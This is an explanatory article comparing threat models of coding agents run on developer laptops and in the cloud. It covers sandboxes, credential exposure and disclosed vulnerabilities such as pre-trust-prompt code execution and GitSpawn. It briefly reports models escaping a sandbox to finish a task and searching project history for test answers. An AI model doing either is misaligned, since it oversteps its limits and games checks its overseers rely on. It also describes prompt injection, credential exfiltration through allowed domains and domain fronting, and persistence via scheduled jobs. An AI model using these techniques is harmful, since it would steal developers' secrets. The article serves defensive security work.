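# Coding agents on developer machines and in the cloud: how the threat models differ

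## What is being compared when people speak of local and cloud coding agents?

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads code, edits files and runs commands in a loop until it has finished a task. Examples include Codex, Devin, Anthropic's Claude Code, and the agents in GitHub Copilot and the code editor Cursor. Older programming assistants completed the line a developer was typing or answered a question with code to copy. An agent installs packages, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. It may then open a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into a shared codebase.

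A local coding agent runs commands on the developer's own machine, next to that person's files, keys and logins. A cloud-hosted agent runs them on a remote machine, which the agent's vendor usually creates for the session. An attacker has different things to steal in each place and different ways of getting them out. But the words "local" and "cloud" describe the difference badly, because a coding agent has several parts that need not all run in the same place.

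### How a coding agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a controlling program called the harness, which, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, provides the tools and manages the text that the model sees.

When a developer types "fix the failing tests", the harness sends that sentence to the model, together with a list of available tools and some facts about the project. The model might reply with a request to run the test suite. A program on some machine runs it, and the harness passes the output, including any error messages, back to the model. The model might then request a search of the source files, the contents of a particular file, an edit, and another test run, one step at a time. A session can include dozens of these steps before the model returns an answer instead of another request.

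The model produces text and an ordinary program acts on it, so the model never operates a computer directly. Whatever a tool returns, such as a file, a web page or a compiler error, is added to the developer's request, and the model produces its next step from the combined text. An outsider who can write to any of those sources can therefore add text to the model's input.

### Where the model, the harness and the commands run

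The model nearly always runs in a data centre, even when people call the agent local. When a developer starts Claude Code in a terminal, the harness and the commands run on the laptop, but each step sends text to a hosted model and waits for the reply. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, draws a "local-cloud" trust boundary wherever code, data or credentials move between a developer's machine and a cloud service. A laptop agent crosses that boundary every time it sends a file's contents to the hosted model, so the boundary does not distinguish laptop agents from cloud agents.

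Product names do not help much either. Cursor sells "Cloud Agents", but in one configuration, described in its *My Machines*, the harness runs in Cursor's cloud while terminal commands, file edits and browser actions run on the developer's own laptop. According to the comparison table in Cursor's *Choose where Cloud Agents run*, such a session uses the laptop's credentials and existing network. The attacker's target is therefore the laptop, and the agent is local in the sense used here.

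Most of the threat model depends on where the commands run, because a command can use the files, network position and credentials of the machine that runs it, regardless of where the request came from. Cursor likewise says the main security difference between its options is where tools run and who operates that environment.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes something close to a natural experiment. Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, first ran both its harness and its commands inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product froze. Anthropic moved the harness out and left the commands in, and its engineers judged the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still limited which files and networks the commands could reach. This is a vendor's judgement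 about its own product, not a measurement. It also holds only as long as the harness cannot run commands outside the virtual machine. Claude Code does have a process with that kind of power. It decides for each command whether to enforce the sandbox (a boundary, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine, around the files and network that a process can reach), and a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user clicking "approve" can lead it to run a command unsandboxed.

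The location of the harness also matters because the harness needs its own credentials. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* presents separating the harness from the commands partly as a way to keep credentials off the machine where code runs. In the service covered by Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, Anthropic runs the harness and the customer's machine runs the commands. The setup guide there tells customers to keep their main API key off that machine, since the agent's commands could read it.

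The model's location mainly affects who can see the code, but it doesn't fully determine it. In the environments that customers run for Claude Code, even if a company sends its model requests to Amazon's or Google's cloud, the whole conversation, including the results of every command, can still go to Anthropic as part of the session's record.

### The arrangements

Five arrangements recur in practice, and one of them comes in two versions.

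| Arrangement | Harness runs on | Commands run on |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line or editor agent | Developer's computer | Developer's computer |
| Vendor's cloud session | Vendor's cloud | Remote machine created for the session |
| Agent in an automated build job | Build machine | Build machine |
| Self-hosted environment (Claude Code) | Customer's server | Customer's server |
| Self-hosted environment (Cursor's worker pools) | Vendor's cloud | Customer's server |
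| Phone or browser steering one's own session | Developer's computer | Developer's computer |

A command-line agent runs in a terminal, and an editor agent runs inside the developer's code editor. Both can access the project folder and, subject to permission and sandbox settings, run any command the developer could type.

In a vendor's cloud session, the developer describes a task on a web page, in a phone app or through a terminal command, and can then close the laptop while the agent works on a remote machine. That machine starts with a fresh copy of the repository (the project's files and their history), not the developer's home folder. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web*, such a session needs access to the developer's GitHub repositories to copy the code and push changes back. A saved configuration sets the session's network access. By default, according to Anthropic's *Configure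 cloud environments*, the session can reach package registries and other approved domains.

Many teams have servers that automatically build and test each proposed change, a practice known as continuous integration. An agent can run as one step of a continuous integration job. Anthropic's glossary lists this use under "non-interactive mode", in which the harness executes a single prompt and exits. Nobody is present to approve commands, and the agent works with whatever credentials the job has.

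A self-hosted environment is a remote machine for agent sessions that runs on the customer's infrastructure instead of the vendor's. Anthropic's *Self-hosted environments* describes a program on the customer's server that collects waiting sessions from Anthropic's queue, copies the repository and starts Claude Code on the same server. In Cursor's version, only the execution of commands moves to the customer, while the harness and the planning stay in Cursor's cloud (Pertschuk, *Run cloud agents on machines you manage*). Both designs keep the working copy of the code on the customer's machine, but they still send command output, which may contain code, to the vendor.

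The last arrangement is the easiest to mistake for a cloud session, because it uses the same web page. With the feature described in Anthropic's *Remote Control*, a developer on a train can steer a session running on a computer at home. Files and commands stay on that computer, which has to remain switched on, while Anthropic stores the transcript. The threat model is that of a laptop agent, except that an attacker could also get in through the account that steers it. Anthropic offers an optional check, off by default, that requires an enrolled device and a recent sign-in. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* contrasts this use of one person's machine with a self-hosted environment, in which a platform team operates shared servers for everyone.

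A comparison of local and cloud agents may mix differences in where an agent runs with differences in how closely a person supervises it. Jha and colleagues grade agents on six levels of autonomy. At level 3, an agent runs commands while a person watches and approves some of them; at level 4, it works alone and the person reviews the finished result. The same agent can work with close supervision in one setting and unattended in the cloud in another. But running unattended doesn't require the cloud, since a developer can also leave an agent unattended on a laptop.

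### What a threat model contains

A threat model is an organised account of what could go wrong with a system. For a coding agent, it has to cover the assets worth protecting, the people or faults that might harm them, the routes into and out of the system, and anything that remains after the session ends.

Anthropic sorts harm by three origins: user misuse, model misbehaviour and outside attackers. Misuse includes carelessness, such as when a developer tells the agent to bypass an annoying check or to run a destructive command without understanding it. Misbehaviour is when the agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen its Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and search a project's change history for the answers to a coding test. Better models make fewer plain mistakes, but they are also better at finding ways around a restriction that nobody thought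 to write down. Outside attackers may attack the agent's software by conventional means or plant instructions for the model. Jha and colleagues list more kinds of attacker, including insiders with legitimate access and suppliers of poisoned packages or plugins.

Prompt injection is the attack route peculiar to these systems. An attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. For example, a repository's README file might include, among its setup notes, a line asking every tool to collect the machine's passwords "for debugging". *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the text need not contain malicious code, since neutral wording is enough. The paper also explains that prompt injection is more serious for coding agents than it was for chatbots, because a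 user can reject a chatbot's bad answer, whereas an injected agent runs a command.

The origins of harm are not always easy to separate. In February 2026, as an exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a prompt that looked like routine work but contained a request to read the cloud credentials on the machine and send them out. The colleague ran it in good faith. Claude Code complied in 24 of 25 repetitions, and the defences inside the model had little to detect because the instruction did come from the user.

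Better models may never eliminate prompt injection, because a language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data, as David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found that attacks succeeded in about a third of scenarios against even the most robust model they tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon with its outer defences switched off. A prudent threat model therefore starts from a hijacked agent, one that is already following an attacker's instructions, and covers what that agent could do.

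The first step is to work out which assets the agent can reach. On a laptop, much of that reach comes from ambient authority, which is access a program has because of where it runs and which user it runs as, without anyone having granted it for the task. If a developer asks an agent to rename a function, the operating system will also let the agent's commands open the file that holds the developer's server keys, because it checks which user a process runs as, not what the task requires. By contrast, a scoped token is a short-lived credential limited to certain resources and actions, such as pushing to one branch of one repository.

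An attacker must also get stolen data out. Egress control limits which outside addresses a machine or process may contact. If a build machine may contact only a package registry, a hijacked agent on it can read a password but cannot send it to the attacker's server. Data can still leave through a permitted address, though. Cowork's rules let it contact Anthropic's servers because it cannot work without them. An outside researcher showed that a planted file could supply the attacker's Anthropic key and instructions to upload the user's documents with it, which put them in the attacker's account. Anthropic closed this gap by rejecting any key but the session's own, and it now treats permitting a domain as permitting everything that anyone can do through it.

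An attacker's code or instructions can survive the end of the session that introduced them, which security engineers call persistence. In tests by Liu and colleagues on 2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot, hijacked assistants installed scheduled jobs that would keep running on the developer's computer. On a machine that the vendor discards, such a job disappears with the disk. But a poisoned instruction file survives if the agent has committed it to the repository and someone merges it, because the next session loads a fresh copy of the same repository, wherever it runs. Anthropic expects this kind of problem to grow as agents carry more memory from one session to the next.

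Blast radius is everything an attacker could read, change or destroy through a hijacked agent. Instructions planted by an attacker can make an agent leak a customer database it can read, or erase one it can write to. If the agent also holds a key to a second server, the blast radius includes that server. Using one compromised machine or credential to reach others is called lateral movement. Anthropic's engineers report that safeguards and training have steadily lowered the chance of a failure, while the possible damage has grown as people give their agents more access. They say that a year earlier they would have immediately rejected giving Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, and that such access is now routine.

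## What can an agent on a developer's machine reach?

A local agent's commands run with the developer's ambient authority, so they can read files that are closed to other users. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can keep its login tokens in a file named `auth.json`. According to Agent Safehouse, a sandboxing project for coding agents, Codex makes this file readable only by its owner. That blocks other accounts on the computer, but not the owner's other programs or a command from a hijacked agent.

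Without a sandbox, the agent can reach whatever the developer can reach. According to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, when Copilot's sandbox is off, the agent's commands have the same access to files, networks and credentials as the user account. The inventory below assumes there is no sandbox.

### Keys, tokens and secrets

SSH keys let a developer log in to servers and code hosts without a password. The private half of the key is usually stored in a folder called `.ssh` in the home directory, where any command that can read files can copy it. Some developers encrypt the key with a passphrase, and many of them then load it into ssh-agent (a background program unrelated to AI agents), which keeps the unlocked key in memory and signs login requests for other programs. A hijacked coding agent cannot extract the key from ssh-agent, but it can request signatures for as long as the key stays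 loaded. An ordinary SSH key has no expiry date, so a stolen copy works until someone deletes the matching public half from every server that accepts it. If a developer uses one key for everything, a stolen copy gives access to both the company's code and the machines that run it.

Cloud providers' command-line tools also store login credentials in the home directory (`~`). *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026), a paper that proposes a new runtime for coding agents, lists the usual places: `~/.aws/credentials` for Amazon, `~/.config/gcloud` for Google, and `~/.kube/config` for Kubernetes, the system many companies use to run their server software. These credentials give access to whatever the developer's role permits, which may include databases, stored files and further secrets. Amazon's long-term access keys work until someone deactivates them, while a login through a company's single sign-on yields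 temporary credentials that usually expire within one to twelve hours. Expiry limits what a thief can do with a copied credential, but it does less against an agent that uses the credential on the developer's machine, because the agent regains access whenever the developer logs in again.

A package registry is a shared library of reusable code, such as npm for JavaScript. Developers who publish there often have a token in a file called `.npmrc` in the home directory, which a process can read. The token may let its holder download the company's private packages. If it allows publishing, an attacker can release a new version of a package under the developer's name, and computers well outside the company may install it automatically. In late 2025, GitHub, which owns npm, capped the life of publishing tokens at 90 days. That limits how long a forgotten token is dangerous, but an attacker needs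 only minutes to publish a malicious release.

Environment variables are named values that a program receives from the program that started it. Developers often use them for access keys, such as a GitHub token that several tools need. An agent started from the developer's terminal receives the terminal's variables and passes them to every command it runs. A command can read a key from these variables without opening a file, so rules about which files it may read don't protect the key. A `.env` file holds the same kind of settings for one project, and it is in the project folder, where the agent has to work. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that these files often contain tokens. Each key typically gives access to one service, such as a test database or a paid web service, and many keys stay valid until someone replaces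 them.

### Sessions, code and network position

When a developer logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the logged-in session. The browser saves its cookies in a profile folder in the home directory. Someone who copies a valid cookie can often enter the account without the password or the second factor. On some systems, cookies are harder to steal than key files. Chrome on macOS encrypts its cookies with a key from the system's password store, which prompts the user before releasing the key to another program. On Linux, the equivalent store usually releases keys to any program the logged-in user runs, and Firefox does not encrypt its cookies at all. The website's settings determine how long a session lasts, from minutes for a bank to months for some email services. The session gives access to everything the account offers, including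 any settings page where the user can create new access keys.

An agent that can operate the browser may not need the cookie. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a browser protection that stops the agent from starting browser tools automatically. When Claude controls the screen, it works on the developer's real desktop, and Anthropic relies on a permission prompt for each application.

Other repositories are usually in neighbouring folders. An agent fixing a bug in one project can read the others' source code, their `.env` files, and any password that was committed and later deleted, since the project's history still contains it. Copied code never expires and can't be revoked. The agent can also change these projects. NVIDIA's team gives the example of a hook, a command that a tool runs automatically at a certain moment. If an attacker's hook gets into a shared repository, it can affect everyone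 who copies the repository. With the developer's saved Git login, the agent can also fetch or alter projects that are not on the laptop.

Docker runs programs in containers, which have their own view of files and processes. On a typical Linux machine, the developer's `docker` command sends requests to a background service with administrator rights. The requests go through `/var/run/docker.sock`, a socket, which is a special file that programs use to exchange messages. A process that is allowed to use this socket can have the service start a container with the computer's whole disk inside it, which can give the process more access than the developer has. Anthropic warns that access to the socket effectively amounts to access to the host system. The attacker doesn't need to steal a credential, and the access lasts as long as the service runs and the account is allowed to use the socket. On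 macOS and Windows, Docker Desktop runs the service in a virtual machine, which confines those administrator rights, but folders that the developer shares with the virtual machine remain exposed.

A VPN connects the laptop to the company's internal network. The VPN program normally changes the routes for the whole machine, so any process can contact an internal wiki, a build server or a test database. The connection lasts until it drops or the company requires a new login, often after some hours. Some internal services require their own login, while others accept requests from anyone already on the network. Similarly, a database or debugging tool running on the laptop may accept commands from any program on the machine without a password.

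### How the built-in sandboxes work

Codex, Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, the terminal version of Copilot, all now come with a sandbox. GitHub was the last of the four, making local sandboxing generally available on 7 October 2026, according to *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German comparison of the tools.

On macOS, all four use Seatbelt, a part of the operating system that applies a list of rules to a process and every process it starts. The system blocks a command from opening a forbidden file regardless of the command's name or who approved it. On Linux, the usual tool is bubblewrap, which runs a command in a separate namespace, a private view of the system where the rest of the disk can be read-only and there can be no outside network access. Codex also uses seccomp, a Linux feature that filters the requests a process makes to the operating system.

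Enforcement has to happen at this level because the harness can't monitor what a command does once it starts. A harness can check the text `npm test` before allowing it, but the command runs whatever scripts the project defines, and those scripts can start other programs. NVIDIA's team therefore considers checks on the command's text insufficient. It also notes that a process sandboxed with Seatbelt or bubblewrap still shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the computer. An attacker who exploits a kernel flaw could break out of the sandbox, so the team recommends virtual machines where possible.

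### Claude Code as a detailed case

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. The developer turns it on with the command `/sandbox` or in a settings file. On Windows, the sandbox works only if Claude Code runs inside WSL2, the Linux system that Windows can host; otherwise, commands run unsandboxed. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed even when the sandbox is turned on, unless a separate setting makes it exit instead.

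With the sandbox on, a command can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folder the developer has added. Some files inside the project stay read-only: Claude Code's settings, Git's hooks and configuration, the file that lists extra tools, and shell startup files. These files determine what runs later outside the sandbox. For example, if a command could add a hook, Claude Code could later run that hook with the user's full access. On Linux, the sandbox also deletes certain files that would make the project folder look like a bare Git repository, one that consists only of Git's own data. It does this because Git can take its configuration from such a folder, and that configuration can name programs to run.

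The command has no direct route to the network. On Linux, it runs in a private network with no link to the real one. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks all connections except those to a proxy, a relay program on the same laptop but outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the name of each requested host against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. Programs that ignore the proxy, including plain `ssh` and most database drivers, cannot connect even to an allowed host. When a command needs a host that isn't on the list, the developer decides whether to allow it in the ordinary interactive mode, and a separate classifier model decides in auto mode. In the mode that skips permission checks, the proxy lets the connection through unless the developer or the company has made the list strict.

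These limits restrict access to several items in the inventory. A sandboxed command cannot edit a neighbouring project. By default, it cannot contact a database on the laptop, and it can reach an internal company server only if someone has allowed that server's name. On macOS, the sandbox blocks Apple Events, the messages one program uses to control another, so a command cannot use them to control an open browser.

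By default, a sandboxed command can read most of the machine. Anthropic gives `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws/credentials` as examples. The command also inherits Claude Code's environment variables, including any secrets in them. Anthropic promised in the launch announcement, *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), that a compromised Claude Code could not steal the user's SSH keys. Under the documented defaults, the sandbox does not stop a hijacked agent from reading the keys, so the promise depends entirely on the network rules that stop it from sending them out.

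Those rules have known weaknesses. By default the proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it judges a connection by the host name that the program supplies. Anthropic warns that a program may use domain fronting, in which it names an allowed host but directs the encrypted request to a different site behind the same provider. Anthropic also warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let stolen data out. A command can also misuse a secret without leaking it. For example, if it has inherited a GitHub token and is allowed to contact GitHub, it can use the token directly.

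A developer can stop sandboxed commands from reading credentials, but must list those credentials by hand because Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to protect. A `deny` entry blocks a file or removes a variable from the command's environment. A `mask` entry gives the command a placeholder, and the proxy swaps in the real value on requests to chosen hosts. If the command writes a masked token to a log, only the placeholder appears there. Masking requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic, through a setting that Anthropic still calls experimental. On macOS, masking works only for variables, and the sandbox blocks any file with a `mask` entry.

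### What runs outside Claude Code's sandbox

The sandbox covers shell commands but not Claude Code's tools for reading, editing and writing files, fetching web pages and searching the web. Permission rules govern those tools instead. If a developer uses the sandbox's settings to block reads of `~/.ssh`, shell commands can no longer open the folder, but the block does not apply to the file-reading tool. Likewise, the sandbox's list of allowed domains does not limit the web-fetching tool. A permission rule that denies reads covers both shell commands and the file-reading tool, because Claude Code copies such rules into the sandbox's configuration.

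Hooks also run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. So do local tool servers, which are programs on the laptop that give the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. A database connector, for example, has whatever access its own code and credentials allow, so an agent inside a strict sandbox may still be able to change a database through the connector. Anthropic's remedy is to run the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or the company's separate sandbox program.

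Some shell commands also run outside the sandbox. Docker doesn't work inside it, so developers who need Docker exempt it, and the exempted command runs with full access. This can undo much of the sandbox's protection. For example, a developer might exempt `docker compose`, which starts containers from a file in the project folder. The agent can edit that file inside the sandbox and then run the command outside it. On Linux, the filter that blocks control sockets is an optional component, so a machine without it doesn't have that protection for Docker's socket.

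When the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox. Depending on the mode, the retry needs approval from the user or a classifier, or needs no approval. Existing permission rules also apply to these retries. If a developer has allowed every command that starts with `curl`, a program that transfers data over the internet, that rule approves the unsandboxed retry without prompting the developer. A setting turns the retries off.

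### Codex, Cursor and Copilot CLI

The other tools make different choices about which assets to protect by default.

| Default | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor | Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on from the start | No | Yes | Yes, in the recommended mode | No |
| Commands can write to | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders | Current and temporary folders, some caches |
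| Commands can read | Most of the machine | Almost the whole machine | Files outside the project, including `~/.ssh` | The repository and selected system and tool folders |
| Internet | No host until someone allows it | Off | Common package and developer sites | On |
| Private network | Allowed names only | Off | Off | Off |
| The repository's Git data | Hooks and configuration read-only | Read-only | Hooks and configuration read-only | Writable |

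Codex has the strictest network default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands have no network access by default, and Codex asks before it edits files outside the workspace or uses the network. OpenAI recommends a read-only mode in folders without version control, where the developer could not easily undo Codex's changes. Cornelißen found the same main defaults in October 2026. But the default mode can read files "almost anywhere", according to OpenAI's account of building Codex's Windows sandbox. Zhao's comparison also lists environment secrets as still present in the native sandboxes of both Codex and Claude Code. A newer system of permission profiles lets the user deny reads of `~/.ssh` or of every `.env` file, but OpenAI's *Permissions* labels it a beta, and it cannot be combined with the older sandbox settings.

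Cursor's sandbox allows connections to a long list of domains so that packages install without prompts. The list includes `github.com` and every address under `googleapis.com`, where anyone can rent storage. According to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, `~/.ssh` is readable by default, so a hijacked agent can read an SSH key and send it to an allowed domain. Cursor also blocks private network addresses, but this protects the VPN connection better than the SSH key. In October 2026 it added a setting that requires approval before the agent reads outside the project. With that setting on, the only thing sandboxed commands can read in `~/.ssh` is the list of known servers.

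Copilot CLI restricts file access more tightly but leaves internet access open. Once the developer enables its sandbox, commands cannot read the whole home directory. They receive placeholders for the Git and GitHub logins, and a local proxy supplies the real ones only to approved destinations. But when outbound internet access is on, a command can send out anything it can read, including the project's source code. Commands can also read other environment variables unless the developer masks them, and masking does not hide secrets in credential files. Sandboxed commands can write to the repository's Git folder, which Codex keeps read-only.

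All these tools let commands run outside the sandbox, but they differ in who decides. In Cursor's recommended mode, a classifier reviews commands that cannot run in the sandbox and reruns of commands that the sandbox blocked. Codex asks the user by default. Copilot CLI also asks the user, and an approved command runs with the ordinary environment, so it receives the real secrets instead of the placeholders. Cornelißen notes that Copilot, unlike Claude Code and Cursor, runs local tool servers inside its sandbox by default. *GitHub Copilot Sandboxing*, a set of notes from the feature's 2026 preview, describes weaker protection for the built-in file tools. Copilot CLI carries out their operations itself and applies the policy in its own software, without enforcement by the operating system.

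### Why the user's approval is a weak boundary

Before it had a sandbox, Claude Code read files without asking but needed the user's approval to write a file, run a shell command or use the network. According to Anthropic, its manual mode still runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking, including `cat`, which prints a file's contents. So the prompts mainly guard against changes and leaks, and an agent may already have read something sensitive by the time it asks for permission.

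Anthropic found in its usage data that people approved about 93% of the prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so a careful reviewer might approve nearly as much. The figure does not show how many harmful requests got through. But reviewing the prompts means watching for a rare harmful request among many harmless ones, which people do badly.

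In Zhao's 50 controlled tasks with 1,500 tool calls, asking about each sensitive action interrupted the agent on 45% to 57% of calls. A typical 30-step task contained 13 to 18 actions that change something. When Zhao replayed 28,087 tool calls from 52 real sessions, a list of pre-approved commands cut the rate from about 53% to about 29%. Zhao is promoting a rival design, so the comparison with it deserves some caution, but the counts show why developers tire of the questions or switch them off.

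Even an attentive developer approving a command sees only its text. `npm test` looks the same whether the project's test script is harmless or an attacker has altered it. The developer would have to read the script, and every program it calls, to know what they were approving. A sandbox restricts the running process, so its restrictions do not depend on the developer understanding the command.

When Anthropic added the sandbox, permission prompts fell by 84%. Anthropic gives no matching figure for attacks prevented. The sandbox plausibly improves security too, because the operating system now blocks many actions that a tired person might have approved, and developers may think more about the few prompts that remain. But those prompts include requests to allow a new host or run a command unsandboxed, and a careless yes to either opens the boundary that made the other prompts unnecessary.

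Experience does not clearly solve the problem. In Anthropic's data, experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users did, though they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. Interrupting works only if the developer notices the agent going wrong in time, and a single command can send a file off the machine.

The vendors have begun to hand the decision to a classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent does more than the user wanted, before they run. A classifier does not get tired as a person does, but this one still misses about one in six. NVIDIA's team would keep human approval for unusual requests but limit what an approval can allow. It advises against remembering approvals, because approving one legitimate edit to a startup file would let a later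 malicious edit through. For the most sensitive files, it recommends a company-wide ban that no user can override.

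## Which attacks succeed because the agent runs on the developer's machine?

An attack depends on the laptop when at least one of its steps needs something only the laptop provides. That might be a folder that arrived by email, a key in the home directory, a settings file that stays on the disk for years, a browser, or access to the company network. One way to check is to imagine the same attack on a throwaway machine, a remote computer that starts with a fresh copy of one repository and disappears when the session ends. Some attacks fail there, others run but there is little to steal, and a few work almost as well as on a laptop.

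### Code that runs before the trust prompt

When a developer opens an unfamiliar folder, many coding agents show a trust prompt, which asks whether the folder is safe to load settings from. Those settings can configure the agent itself. Claude Code, for example, reads `.claude/settings.json` in the project folder, which can include hooks, commands that Claude Code runs automatically. Teams like this because everyone who copies the project gets the same configuration, but it also lets anyone who can commit to the project choose commands that run on colleagues' computers.

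In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point describe three flaws of this kind that they found and reported to Anthropic in 2025. They began with a hook that opened the calculator, a common harmless stand-in for malware. Claude Code showed its trust prompt, and when they clicked to proceed, the calculator opened. They had expected to approve the hook separately because the prompt mentioned running files "with your permission". Anthropic responded with a more explicit warning.

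They then got a command to run without the user clicking anything. A project can list MCP servers for the agent to start, and the project's own settings could approve those servers in advance. Claude Code started the server, and so ran the attacker's command, before the user had answered the trust prompt. Anthropic fixed this 19 days after the report.

Their last finding was that a project setting could redirect Claude Code's model requests to another address without running a command. Claude Code made several requests before the developer could answer the prompt. Each one carried the developer's Anthropic API key, so an attacker's server could collect the key from anyone who started the tool in the folder. The key also exposed other people's work, because files in Anthropic's shared workspaces belong to the workspace, not to the person who uploaded them. Claude Code now makes no network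 requests until the user accepts the prompt.

Nizry, a researcher at the software company Sonar, reached the same result through Git, the program that tracks a project's changes, in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*. Claude Code ran `git status` at startup. Git has a performance setting, `core.fsmonitor`, that holds a command, and Git reads it from a file in the project's own `.git` folder. The project's author could therefore choose a command that Claude Code would trigger before asking the developer anything. Anthropic moved `git status` to after the prompt. Nizry then found five other Git commands that still ran early, and used one of them to start a program that the project named as its signature checker. Anthropic closed these routes by version 2.0.71, in December 2025.

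Three of the reports that Anthropic received between mid-2025 and January 2026 described attacks that exploited code that ran before the user had consented. Anthropic fixed each problem by waiting until after the trust prompt to read the project's configuration. It now advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet.

### GitSpawn

On 1 September 2026, the company Manifold Security published findings, which it called GitSpawn, on the same Git weakness that Nizry had found. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) counts eight flaws in seven command-line agents. Coding agents call Git in the background to learn which branch they are on and which files have changed, and Git then runs a command named in a setting inside the project. Since the harness makes these calls itself, the command runs outside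 the sandbox, with the user's full access and no approval prompt. A better model or a stricter sandbox around the agent's commands would not help, because the attack bypasses both.

The moment of attack varied. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the command ran before the user accepted the trust prompt. In Qwen Code it ran before the user had even logged in, and in Grok Build on the first keystroke. paddo (2026), in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, a developer's blog post, collects the vendors' replies:

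| Agent | Vendor's handling of the report | Status on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | Published three vulnerability records | Fixed in 0.131.0 |
| goose | Acknowledged it | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Cursor | Closed it as a duplicate | Fixed |
| Claude Code, at startup | Closed it as a duplicate | Fixed in 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, cloud review command | Closed it as a duplicate of an internal ticket | Open in 2.1.252 |
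| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | Accepted it | Open in 0.22.3 |
| Grok Build (xAI) | Closed it as a duplicate of a report it had rated merely informative | Open in 1.0.13 |
| Hermes Agent | No assessment after six contacts | Open in 0.21.0 |

Five of the eight reports were duplicates, and OpenAI credited its three records to three unrelated research groups. If that many people found the same vulnerability independently, attackers can probably find it too.

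Microsoft's code editor VS Code closed this route in 2021 by running no Git commands until the user trusts the folder. According to paddo's reading, Anthropic instead removes the dangerous settings each time Claude Code calls Git. With that approach, every new feature that calls Git needs the same protection, and the cloud review command, which Anthropic added after its earlier fix, did not get it. That would also explain how Manifold found the old startup behaviour again in a version from June 2026, seven months after Anthropic first removed it. When paddo set the same trap in a test folder on a later version, 2.1.259, the planted command did not run, but the test did not cover the cloud review command.

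GitSpawn is greatly limited by the fact that an ordinary clone does not carry it, because Git leaves out the source repository's local configuration. The attacker has to deliver the folder with its `.git` directory intact, for example in a zip archive, on a shared drive or on a USB stick. Developers receive projects this way from clients or colleagues, but less often than they clone them.

### What a "yes" to the trust prompt allows

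Some attacks can still work when the tool waits for the developer's approval. In Codex, according to Datadog Security Labs, a project that the developer has trusted can start its own local MCP server before the developer types anything. Codex gives the project's hooks a second review before the first prompt, but not its servers. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI can load a project's changed settings without asking again, because the tools attach trust to the folder. Someone who takes over a contributor's account could therefore add a harmful setting to a project that a developer approved months ago. Mindgard proposes attaching trust to the content that runs and asking again whenever it changes.

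GitSpawn mostly fails on a throwaway remote machine because the machine gets its files by cloning. Attacks through project settings can still reach it, because `.claude/settings.json` is an ordinary file in the repository and a clone includes it. So can a variant that Rapid7 describes in Copilot CLI before version 1.0.43, in which the attacker nests a bare repository inside the project and Git picks up its settings. Code from either source could run on the remote machine, but it would not have access to a home directory full of keys, which is the main reason to run code before the trust prompt. The prompt also matters less there, because often nobody is present to answer it.

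### Theft of credentials from the disk

Many attacks on laptops need no flaw in the agent's software, because the developer's credentials are in well-known places and the agent can read them. The attacker only has to get a suitable instruction into the agent's input.

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the attack came through the developer, who pasted a colleague's prompt into Claude Code. Claude Code sent out the cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs of that prompt. The prompt worked reliably, but the result doesn't measure how often such emails would succeed in general. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

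It concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, through egress controls that block the outgoing request and file limits that keep `~/.aws` out of reach. Claude Code's sandbox does not fully provide either by default, since it leaves the credentials readable and can leave the developer to decide whether to allow a new host. A developer who has just pasted in the task may well assume the new host is part of the job.

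After the exercise, the researchers shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat service, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack. The researchers then added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the instructions.

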